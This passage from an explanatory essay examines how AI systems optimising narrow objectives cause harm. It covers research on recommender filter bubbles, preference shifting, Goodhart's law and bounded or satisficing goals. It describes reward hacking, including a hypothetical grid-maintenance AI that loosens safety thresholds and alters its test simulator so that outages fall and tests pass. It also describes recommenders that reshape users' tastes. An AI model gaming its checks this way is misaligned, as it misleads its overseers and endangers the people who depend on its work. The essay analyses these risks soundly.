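The study had no comparison group exempt from the rules, and pupils who know about a legal limit may understate how much they play. China restricted homework and private tutoring at the same time, so the researchers could not isolate the gaming rule's effect. Their results are compatible with a small reduction in gaming or none, which is disappointing for a law that permits only about three hours in an ordinary week.

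All these rules restrict people who want to keep watching or playing. A limit on a program's running time, such as the clinic's one minute, is much easier to enforce, because the operator controls the computer and the patients have no reason to extend the calculation. The poor record of screen-time limits is therefore weak evidence against limits on computing. The recommender in the table is a problem for both kinds of limit, because the narrowing happens while it obeys the limit.

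## What studies of recommenders show

In this example, Campolo assumes that a recommender trained on viewing time narrows what people see, and that the narrowing harms them. Researchers have tested both assumptions on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X, mostly with political material. They found that recommenders select some posts that leave people angrier and slightly more hostile to political opponents. The evidence that filter bubbles change people's opinions is much weaker.

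### Four terms that people confuse

*“Down the Rabbit Hole” of Vaccine Misinformation on YouTube* distinguishes echo chambers from filter bubbles. An echo chamber forms when people follow friends and accounts that share their views, and so hear the same opinions repeatedly. In a filter bubble, an algorithm selects the like-minded content instead. Campolo's complaint is about filter bubbles, since an echo chamber can form on a site that has no recommender.

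A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that become more extreme over time. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* that a filter bubble only has to keep offering more of the same.

Polarisation is a change in people rather than in their feeds. It can mean that their opinions on an issue move towards the extremes (ideological polarisation) or that they become more hostile to the opposing party (affective polarisation). Someone with firm views could spend a year in a filter bubble without becoming more polarised, while someone who sees many posts from the other side could become more hostile because the posts are insulting. A study that finds no polarisation therefore doesn't show that there is no filter bubble.

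### Whether YouTube narrows what people watch

If a person watches partisan videos and YouTube recommends more of them, either could be causing the other. Hosseinmardi's team used bots to separate the two effects. Four bots, each logged in to its own Google account, watched the same 60 videos that a real person had watched in 2021 or 2022, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history. The other three followed recommendations. One chose the top "up next" video, another chose a random video from the sidebar, and the third chose a random video from the homepage.

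The researchers repeated this for 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from the small group whose news viewing leaned far right. On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The estimated gap was 0.029 for "up next" videos and 0.047 for the homepage, on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation (typical spread) of 0.08. The gap was largest for the people who had watched the most far-right material.

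YouTube's recommendations also changed when viewing habits changed. After a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations disappeared from its sidebar within 30 to 40 videos. A few were still on its homepage after 90 videos.

This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes most people towards extremes, at least since 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to reduce borderline content. Liu and colleagues found something similar in the YouTube recommendations they collected for their own study, where extreme videos led on average to slightly more moderate ones. But the comparison is with what partisan people chose for themselves, and a recommender could be less extreme than those choices and still offer a narrow selection. The recorded histories also don't measure preference alone, because they include videos that people clicked on because of YouTube's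 earlier recommendations.

The scale also does not measure variety. Someone who was recommended only football would score close to zero for partisanship, even though this is the kind of narrowing in the example of topics A and B. None of the experiments discussed here measures such narrowing directly.

### Whether a one-sided selection changes opinions

Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change opinions. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 people in the United States for four experiments. In the first three, each person watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, one at a time, from sets of four recommendations. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the previous video, while for others the four were split evenly between the two sides.

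The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Their opinions hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the researchers could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment, and most groups showed none. The exceptions were both in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 in a conservative direction and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

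The fourth experiment tested rabbit holes by showing participants a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase made no detectable difference. The side the videos took did affect moderates, which suggests that the method could detect persuasion.

However, the average session lasted 23 minutes, and a real viewer may use a recommender for years. The samples were also too small to rule out serious effects on a few vulnerable people. If recommendations radicalised one user in 10,000, a study of 8,883 people would probably include one such person or none, but about 24,700 of the 247 million Americans who regularly use YouTube would be radicalised. Paul, in *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, quotes researchers who make the same point about small effects and YouTube's enormous audience. This possibility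 is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the effect exists.

### Why switching a feed off may show nothing

Researchers can run longer experiments when they work with a platform. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a newest-first feed for consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Up to three months after the experiment began, their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party had not detectably changed.

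Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that this experiment and three related ones show the limits of trying to reduce polarisation by altering feeds. That seems fair as a claim about removing an algorithm, but the algorithm may still have had an effect when people first started using it.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested both switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off. The researchers paid 4,965 American X users to stay on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment. As in the Facebook study, moving some of these people to the chronological feed did not change their political opinions.

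The remaining quarter had been using the chronological feed, and switching some of them to the algorithm did affect their political views. Of those who were switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switched users were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Their party loyalty and hostility to the other party stayed the same.

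Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media. Of the people who switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People keep following such accounts after they leave the algorithmic feed, so the chronological feed still shows them posts from accounts the algorithm introduced. If this is right, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off will underestimate the algorithm's effect. The explanation also suggests that Campolo's random videos, which start after a set time, would come too late to undo some of the earlier selection.

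The estimated effect of switching the recommender on comes from only about 1,200 people, who may respond differently from other users because they had all been using a setting that most users don't. Their opinions also became more conservative overall, which looks more like a general slant in what X promoted than a separate bubble for each person. The effect on views of the Trump investigations may be an exception, since it seems to have been concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters.

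Readers will disagree, depending on their politics, about whether a shift to the right is harmful. But a shift in either direction raises the same problem, because the system changes the opinions of people who only asked it for interesting posts.

### What engagement ranking selects

Engagement means measurable behaviour such as watching, liking, replying to or sharing a post. Platforms rank posts by predicted engagement partly because they can record engagement for every user, whereas few users fill in surveys about what they value. Engagement is therefore a proxy, like the clinic's number of patients. Twitter was a good place to compare engagement with what people said they wanted.

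Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from.

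The tweets that the ranking selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. The biggest difference was in anger, which was higher in the ranked political tweets by 0.75 standard deviations, a large gap. Readers also felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

For tweets in general, engagement was a reasonable proxy for what users wanted to see. They said they wanted to see the ranked tweets very slightly more than the newest ones. But they valued the ranked political tweets less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. People evidently respond to some political posts they would prefer not to see, and a system that learns only from responses will keep showing those posts.

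Milli and colleagues then tried a different objective. They picked the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see from the roughly twenty the user had rated. This list was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. So an objective based on what people say they want could strengthen a filter bubble, even as it reduces other harms. When the researchers broke ties between equally valued tweets in favour of less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

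This is a rough simulation of a different feed because there were only twenty tweets per person to choose from. The study also covered each user's feed at a single time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It shows what the ranking selected and how people felt right after reading those tweets, but not how they felt a week later.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) covers that longer period, using X during the 2024 election campaign. Its 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered the feed as it loaded, so the study didn't need X's cooperation. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices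 or opposition to compromise. For a week, the extension moved these posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. Comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group (margin of error 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more ended it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues calculate that Americans' feelings towards the other party have taken about three years to cool by two degrees.

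People also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, out of 100, while they scrolled through the calmer feed. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The extension moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down the first group's feeds but added only 11 a day to the second group's, yet the effects were about the same size. Adding a few hostile posts may matter as much as demoting many, or the margins of error may be too wide to show a real difference.

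Piccardi and colleagues chose people who already saw a fair amount of politics, in an election summer, and measured the effect for only a week, so they can't say whether it would last. Their result is still compatible with the failure to find any effect on Facebook. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and on Facebook it reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content, so the effects may have cancelled out. The extension changed one thing, which the researchers chose because they expected it to cause harm.

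Like the rule that reserved time for the clinic's complicated patients, this restricts something the objective leaves out. It also seems to have had little effect on engagement, since the time people spent on X, their likes and their reposts did not change by a statistically significant amount. Losses too small for this experiment to detect would still matter to a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

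### How a recommender could gain by changing its users

So far, the harm has come from a recommender that responds to tastes people already have. AI safety researchers also worry about a recommender that changes people's tastes because the new ones are easier to satisfy.

Suppose a user watches each video about topic A for 6 minutes. They watch the first video about topic D for only 5 minutes, but each D video makes them more interested in the topic, so they watch the next one for half a minute longer. Ten A videos add up to 60 minutes, and ten D videos add up to 72.5 (5 + 5.5 + 6 and so on up to 9.5). A recommender that scores only the next video shows A, while one that maximises total watch time over ten videos shows D and gains 12.5 minutes by changing what the user likes.

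A limit on planning can remove the incentive to choose D, but the company might bring it back by accident. Over five videos the two topics tie at 30 minutes, so a recommender that looks ahead by fewer than five has no reason to choose D. Suppose the company tests two versions for a month, and neither looks beyond the next video. One always shows A, while the other overestimates D and so introduces some users to it. The second version does worse in the first few days, but by the end of the month its users are watching more, so the company keeps it. The test has selected for a change in users that no part of the software planned.

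Krueger, Maharaj and Leike described this problem in 2020 in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the data it will later receive, here by changing the users who produce it. In small simulations, including one of a simplified recommender, they trained systems only for immediate results, but some began to influence their own future data once an outer process kept and copied the best performers.

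Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users with changeable tastes in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). When they trained recommenders to maximise long-term engagement, the recommenders shifted users' tastes in ways that increased engagement. They also trained a model on past behaviour to predict such shifts before anyone used a new recommender, and penalised shifts outside a range they considered safe. The penalised recommenders still achieved good engagement. However, someone has to decide which shifts are safe, and people's tastes also change for good reasons, such as learning to enjoy jazz.

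All of these users were simulated, and the researchers chose how the users' tastes would respond. Evidence from real platforms covers only parts of the mechanism. Milli and colleagues note that platforms compare ranking algorithms in tests on users and look for the ones that keep people coming back, which is the kind of outer process that Krueger and colleagues had in mind. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm increased use and changed which accounts people followed. But nobody seems to have shown that a platform's algorithm did best in such a test because it changed people's tastes. It could have done best by finding posts that suited the tastes people already had. To tell which happened, researchers would need the company's test records and a measure of users' preferences from before they were exposed to the algorithm.

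### Compulsive use and the courts

The lawsuits against social media companies mostly concern a different harm: people, especially children, use the apps more than they want to or than is good for them. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction, Jury Awards $6M*, the jurors voted 10–2 on every count and blamed infinite scrolling, autoplay, beauty filters and algorithmic recommendations. They held Meta, which owns Instagram, responsible for 70% of the damages and YouTube for the rest.

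Reports differ on the legal basis for the verdict. IBTimes UK describes a "design defect", while The Hans India's *Jury Finds Meta, YouTube Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* describes negligence and a failure to warn users of the risks. On either account, the jury did not have to decide how much of the harm came from recommendations rather than the other features, or estimate what the apps do to an average child. Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app.

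Both companies said they would appeal. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). More than 1,600 similar cases are pending, or more than 2,000 according to IBTimes UK. *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that another major trial of Meta began in August, with possible damages of up to $1 trillion.

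The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a separate case that was partly about a different issue. The News International's *'Addictive by design'* reports that the jury found Meta liable for exposing minors to sexually explicit material and predators.

A time limit is an obvious remedy for compulsive use, which was also the European Commission's concern about TikTok. The cases therefore lend little support to Campolo's claim that harm continues within the limit. They do support the broader claim that narrow software can seriously harm some users, though a verdict about one person is weaker evidence than a good experiment.

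### What remains of Campolo's example

The best-supported harm is that engagement ranking selects angry and hostile political posts, including posts that users say they don't want. There is also decent evidence that such posts make people feel colder towards their political opponents for at least a week, and that X's algorithm changed some opinions in 2023. The claim that filter bubbles radicalise large numbers of people has little support, and the best studies of YouTube mostly provide evidence against it. Effects over many years remain possible, because no experiment has run that long.

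If filter bubbles turn out to do little harm, Campolo can make the same argument about hostile posts instead of one-sided ones, since a recommender that scores posts by engagement can select hostile posts from the first minute of a session. One advantage of this example is that researchers have measured the harm in experiments with real users.

The measured effects are small, which matters if the standard is acceptable harm. A reader who thinks most proxies are decent could point out that Twitter's users were slightly happier with the ranked tweets overall. Many people would accept a two-degree change in feelings in return for a feed they enjoy. The case for acting rests more on how little a platform would lose by reducing the harm than on the size of the harm. Halving a session would remove roughly half of the hostile posts and half of everything else. Piccardi and colleagues removed 91%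 of the hostile posts by reordering the feed, and people kept using X about as much as before.

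## Why a limited system can still damage what its objective omits

The clinic's timetable and the social media feed both do harm by giving something scarce, such as a doctor's day or a reader's attention, to what the objective measures, at the expense of things people value that it omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of this pattern and proved under what conditions it makes people worse off. They treat the system as a black box that keeps raising its score on the objective, so the result doesn't depend on whether the system is general or an agent.

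### The model

The model describes the world by L attributes, all of which people value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, the four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. A function U gives the value to people of each state of the world, and it increases with every attribute. A second function, C, represents scarcity. It also increases with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. For the recommender, the scarce resources are users' attention and screen space. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

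The designer gives the system an objective that counts only J of the L attributes. It then changes the world gradually until the objective is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system has finished optimising but an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the resource, which the system could use to raise a counted attribute. That would increase the objective, so the system had not finished.

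This argument depends on scarcity. The program can fill an empty appointment without making anyone wait, but once the day is full, it can fit in more routine patients only by removing complicated ones.

The theorem doesn't establish harm, because the lowest level of an omitted attribute may be tolerable, or the gains elsewhere may outweigh the loss. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the final value falls below any chosen level. The first is that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every number u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact.) The first condition tends to hold when people gain less and less from each further unit of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses. The second is that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough.

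### Twelve hours

Suppose a program plans the twelve waking hours of pupils at a boarding school. It assigns x1 hours to mathematics, x2 to reading and x3 to everything else, including meals, play and rest. The true value of a day to the pupils is ln(x1·x2·x3), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra hour of an activity is worth less than the one before, and the value falls without limit as any of x1, x2 or x3 approaches zero. The program's objective is ln(x1·x2), which omits x3.

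The pupils start with two hours of each of the two subjects and eight hours of everything else. Every week the program takes one hour from everything else and adds half an hour to each subject.

| Week | Mathematics | Reading | Everything else | Objective | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.20 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
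| 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |

The pupils benefit for the first four weeks because they started with few lessons and plenty of free time. After that, each hour of free time they lose is worth more than the lessons that replace it. By week 7 they are worse off than at the start, and the true value falls without limit as week 8 approaches, even though the objective rises throughout.

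If this program works at half the speed, it reaches the same end after sixteen weeks instead of eight. If the school instead caps each subject at five hours, the program stops at a value of 3.91, which is better than the start but below the peak. A cap of four hours would stop it at the peak, and a cap of six would have no effect. To choose the right cap, the school has to know what the pupils' free time is worth, which the objective omits.

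The school could also let the program control fewer hours. If the program can reassign only three of the eight free hours, the schedule ends with 3.5 hours of each subject and five of everything else. The value is then 4.11, and it cannot fall below that however hard the program optimises. If the program can reassign seven hours, the value ends at 3.41. In each case, the effect depends on how much free time the limit protects, even if nobody considered free time when setting it.

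Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the omitted attributes are held constant, every gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. But if x3 has to stay at eight hours, the program has only four hours of lessons to divide, and two hours of each is already the best division. The pupils are safe, but they lose the improvement of the first four weeks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has fully identified.

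### How much the theorem shows about catastrophe

The loss is unlimited only if x3 can get close to zero. If the law guaranteed pupils at least 65 minutes a day outside lessons, the program could never leave them worse off than at the start. A guarantee of two hours would keep the final value at 3.91 or above.

The loss is also limited in a version of the recommender example where value is the sum of the four attributes and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the objective is the sum of only advertising revenue and engagement quality. The system then raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers diversity and well-being to zero, for a total value of about 14.1. People lose about 29% of the best possible value, which is serious but not catastrophic.

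Inferring a catastrophe from the theorem requires evidence that a real system can reduce something vital far enough to cause one. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper and similar ones don't address which models would be informative about extinction.

Many attributes that an objective omits still help to achieve it, which gives a system a reason to protect them. The model also leaves out this protection, because it assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the counted ones. Tired and hungry pupils learn less, for example, so if the program's objective were exam results, it would have a reason to schedule meals and some rest. However, it would provide these only up to the point where they stopped improving results, so pupils would get enough rest to pass exams but perhaps not enough to enjoy their childhood.

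### Goodhart's law

The general name for this kind of failure is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four variants:

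- **Regressional:** choosing the options with the highest scores also selects for errors in the score, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone (an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019)).
- **Extremal:** optimisation leads to unusual conditions in which the proxy no longer tracks the goal, as when the wind is too strong for a gauge to measure accurately.
- **Causal:** someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades.
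- **Adversarial:** someone with different aims exploits the proxy, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The school's problem is mainly extremal, because lesson hours are a good proxy only within the range the school has experienced.

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law need not cause damage. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, options with high scores are still better than average, just not as good as their scores suggest. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, questions whether this variant was part of the original law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more broadly that these mechanisms don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimisation always makes things worse.

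### Whether strong optimisation usually backfires

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers will probably cause harm if they keep optimising general-purpose AI. They start from two kinds of error. Training never fully achieves its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search ends before it finds the best solution. The objective also never captures everything that developers want. What the system does therefore always differs from what developers intend.

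The next step in the argument relies on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which writes the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and examines what happens to G among the options with the highest M. The result depends on how common extreme errors are. Human height has light tails, meaning that extreme values are vanishingly rare, whereas wealth has heavy tails, with a few people thousands of times richer than most. If errors are heavy-tailed, the highest-scoring options may score so well mostly because of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even when the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive.

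Maier and colleagues think the unfavourable case is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because its errors can grow in any of the many directions its objective leaves free. Nobody can find the breaking point in advance, so they call for a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early. For systems that are also agents, they add the premise of instrumental convergence and conclude that people would eventually lose control.

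The first part of this argument is convincing, but the mathematics supports the rest less strongly than Maier and colleagues suggest. They claim that avoiding the harmful case requires errors with thinner tails than the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's first theorem is a counterexample. In it, the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, so the error has the thicker tail. As optimisation increases, the average value of the goal rises and then levels off, so further optimisation does no harm.

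When El-Mhamdi and Hoang pair a bounded goal with a much heavier-tailed error, the goal's average value first rises with optimisation, then falls back to what picking at random would give. People lose the whole benefit of optimising but end up no worse off than if they hadn't tried. The loss is unlimited only in a specially constructed case, where worse options have heavier-tailed errors.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow the goal and the error to depend on each other. If both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the error, optimising the proxy keeps improving the goal. They also construct an example in which optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. They call this "strong" Goodhart, whereas El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the term for a negative correlation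 between proxy and goal among the top options, so a result about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

The constructed case with unlimited loss is less artificial than it may seem. At the boarding school, the difference between the objective and the true value is ln(x1·x2) − ln(x1·x2·x3), or −ln(x3). This error grows without limit as free time (x3) approaches zero, so it is largest for the worst timetables. An objective that omits something vital can easily have errors of this kind. Maier and colleagues' argument would be stronger if it relied more on such omissions and less on the general theory of tails.

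El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose between versions of the recommender underestimated this effect. Among 100,000 versions, the one that did best in the test scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. Across all versions, test scores and true scores correlated at 0.8, which would normally look reassuring. They acknowledge that this is a toy simulation, but the recommender failed this badly without having general intelligence.

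Evidence from real AI training is mixed. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate each answer. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso measured the tails of these models' scores and found them consistent with light-tailed error, the favourable case. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, because heavy tails are common in the real world. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a pattern closer to what Maier and colleagues expect, in which high scores go with real quality early in training but strong optimisation later favours unusual answers that score well for superficial reasons. Both findings could be true, because a proxy can fail in unfamiliar conditions without having heavy-tailed errors.

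If nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, nobody can be sure that a limit comes before it. A stricter limit is more likely to be safe, but it also gives up more of the benefit. For example, if the school's governors stopped the program after one week, the pupils would miss three more weeks of improvement.

### Revising the objective before it is too late

One objection is that people can change an objective after seeing its effects. The school can look at its pupils after a few weeks and change the program. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most known cases of reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designers didn't want) are benign, and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards.

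In a second version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person can replace the objective or switch the system off at regular intervals. They prove that the outcome will improve if the objective always includes the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, and if the system doesn't change the world too much between reviews. They also assume that the system wastes nothing, so it lowers omitted attributes only as far as needed to raise the included ones. Without that assumption, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the system off immediately.

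At the school, an extra hour of an activity is worth roughly 1/x, where x is the number of hours pupils already spend on it. At the start this is 1/2 for each subject and 1/8 for free time, so it makes sense to count only lessons. By week 4 an extra hour of either subject or of free time is worth 1/4. By week 6 an extra free hour is worth 1/2 and an extra lesson only 1/5, so the school should be counting free time. If the head teacher reviews the timetable every two weeks, the mistake does the pupils little harm. If the first review is after seven weeks, the pupils are by then worse off than when they started.

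After seven weeks, the half-speed program has moved only 3.5 hours, and the value is 4.15, almost at its peak. Slowing a system down doesn't change where it ends up, but it gives people time to intervene if somebody is checking.

They also have to check the right thing. A head teacher who looks only at the number of lessons will see steady progress until the pupils collapse. Even one who looks at the pupils may get little warning, because the value falls by 0.25 between weeks 4 and 6, by 0.50 in the following week, and without limit in the week after. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failures as particularly frightening because behaviour can change sharply, "often with little or no warning".

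Revising the objective also comes too late if the first visible failure is irreversible. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid and whose objective is to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The system loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator used to test its code. The number of outages falls and the tests go well, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The operators could fix the objective after such a blackout, but people may already have died.

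Marklund and colleagues argue that designers can exclude any failure they know about, but there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable system will cause a catastrophe unless its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is a very strong assumption, since someone who knows that people dislike one blackout can be fairly sure they would dislike the next. They also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, but knowing the value of one group still reveals nothing about the others. The theorems are a good reason to doubt that designers can anticipate everything, but they don't show that a catastrophe is likely for any actual system.

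Finally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that revision works only if the system does not hinder people's ability to change its objective. A video recommender or a timetabling program cannot block such a change, but its owner may be reluctant to make one, as Kentucky's allegations about TikTok suggest.

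## Modest goals and limits on how hard a system optimises

At the boarding school, the timetabling program helped the pupils for four weeks and did harm only because it carried on. A system that settled for a good score instead of the highest one might avoid much of the damage, even if nobody knew what its objective left out. To build such a system, researchers have tried giving it a goal it can finish, having it choose at random among good options, penalising it for departing from familiar behaviour, and stopping its training early.

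### Goals that a system can finish

Bostrom discussed a factory AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Even though this goal is limited, the system would never finish if it maximised its chance of having met the goal, because it can never be completely sure of its count. It could raise the probability slightly by recounting, installing better cameras, or adding more computers to check the cameras.

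Suppose the system has made its paperclips, there is a 1% chance that it miscounted them, and each recount divides that chance by ten. The first recount gains 0.9 percentage points, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so a system with no penalty for recounting has no reason to stop. If each recount carries a penalty equivalent to 0.05 percentage points, the system recounts twice and then stops. Drexler's condition that resource use must count against the system therefore matters a great deal here. Even a small penalty is enough, provided it also covers resources that the system takes without paying for them.

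Another solution is to replace the maximiser with a satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 99% certainty, the paperclip maker stops without recounting.

Stuart Armstrong argued in the LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer is no safer than a maximiser if it can rewrite itself. A maximiser can expect to score at least as well as a satisficer in the same position. So if a satisficer could reach its threshold through a complicated plan, it could also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser and planning later, which might well be simpler.

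This shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, which is less than the title claims. A satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold gains nothing by changing. A commenter on the post described a case where it must change. A satisficer that needs an expected nine paperclips enters a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, the host offers it nine, which it can refuse to get ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten, so it expects nine. The satisficer can therefore reach its threshold only by rewriting itself. Another commenter replied that a satisficer that chose a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting itself. But it would then act like a maximiser in this game, so the reply supports Armstrong's point more than it refutes it.

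The commenters also disagreed about what the threshold applies to. A one in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of ten paperclips, so a satisficer with a threshold of nine expected paperclips could accept that gamble and almost certainly end up with none. A designer can prevent this by counting no more than nine paperclips in any outcome and maximising the expected count. But such a system is a maximiser with a bounded objective, and it has the same reason to keep checking as Bostrom's factory.

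A more basic problem is that the definition of a satisficer doesn't determine which acceptable option it takes. Armstrong seems to have moved towards this view, since LessWrong's index page *Satisficer* lists a March 2015 post of his called "Satisficers' undefined behaviour". This matters for everyday harm too. Suppose the clinic's program accepts any timetable with at least 42 patients. That threshold permits the good timetable that the 80-minute rule produced, with 40 routine patients and two complicated ones, but doesn't favour it. The program could also book the usual 48 routine patients, or stop after booking 42 routine patients and leave the doctor idle for an hour in which a complicated patient would have fitted.

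Critics of bounded goals often argue by finding loopholes. Someone proposes a goal, a critic describes how a very capable system could meet it by killing everyone, the proposer adds a condition, and the critic finds another loophole. Defenders answer that this exchange proves less than it seems to, because each loophole may be much harder to exploit than the last. For example, a system might be given the goal of making at most a million paperclips, within a year, for under $10,000, without directly or indirectly causing a death. To meet this goal by taking over the world, it would have to defeat every army without a single fatal accident, and because of the cap it would gain nothing over simply using the paperclip machine it already has.

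This is a good argument about catastrophe, at least for systems that are not vastly more capable than people. It assumes that builders can make a system pursue the goal they wrote down, which is a separate, unsolved problem. The approach also suits some jobs better than others, since a company can't easily divide a ten-year research programme into small goals with fixed ends. And it offers little protection against everyday harm, since a factory could meet all four conditions and still kill the fish in the nearest river.

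### Choosing at random among the better options

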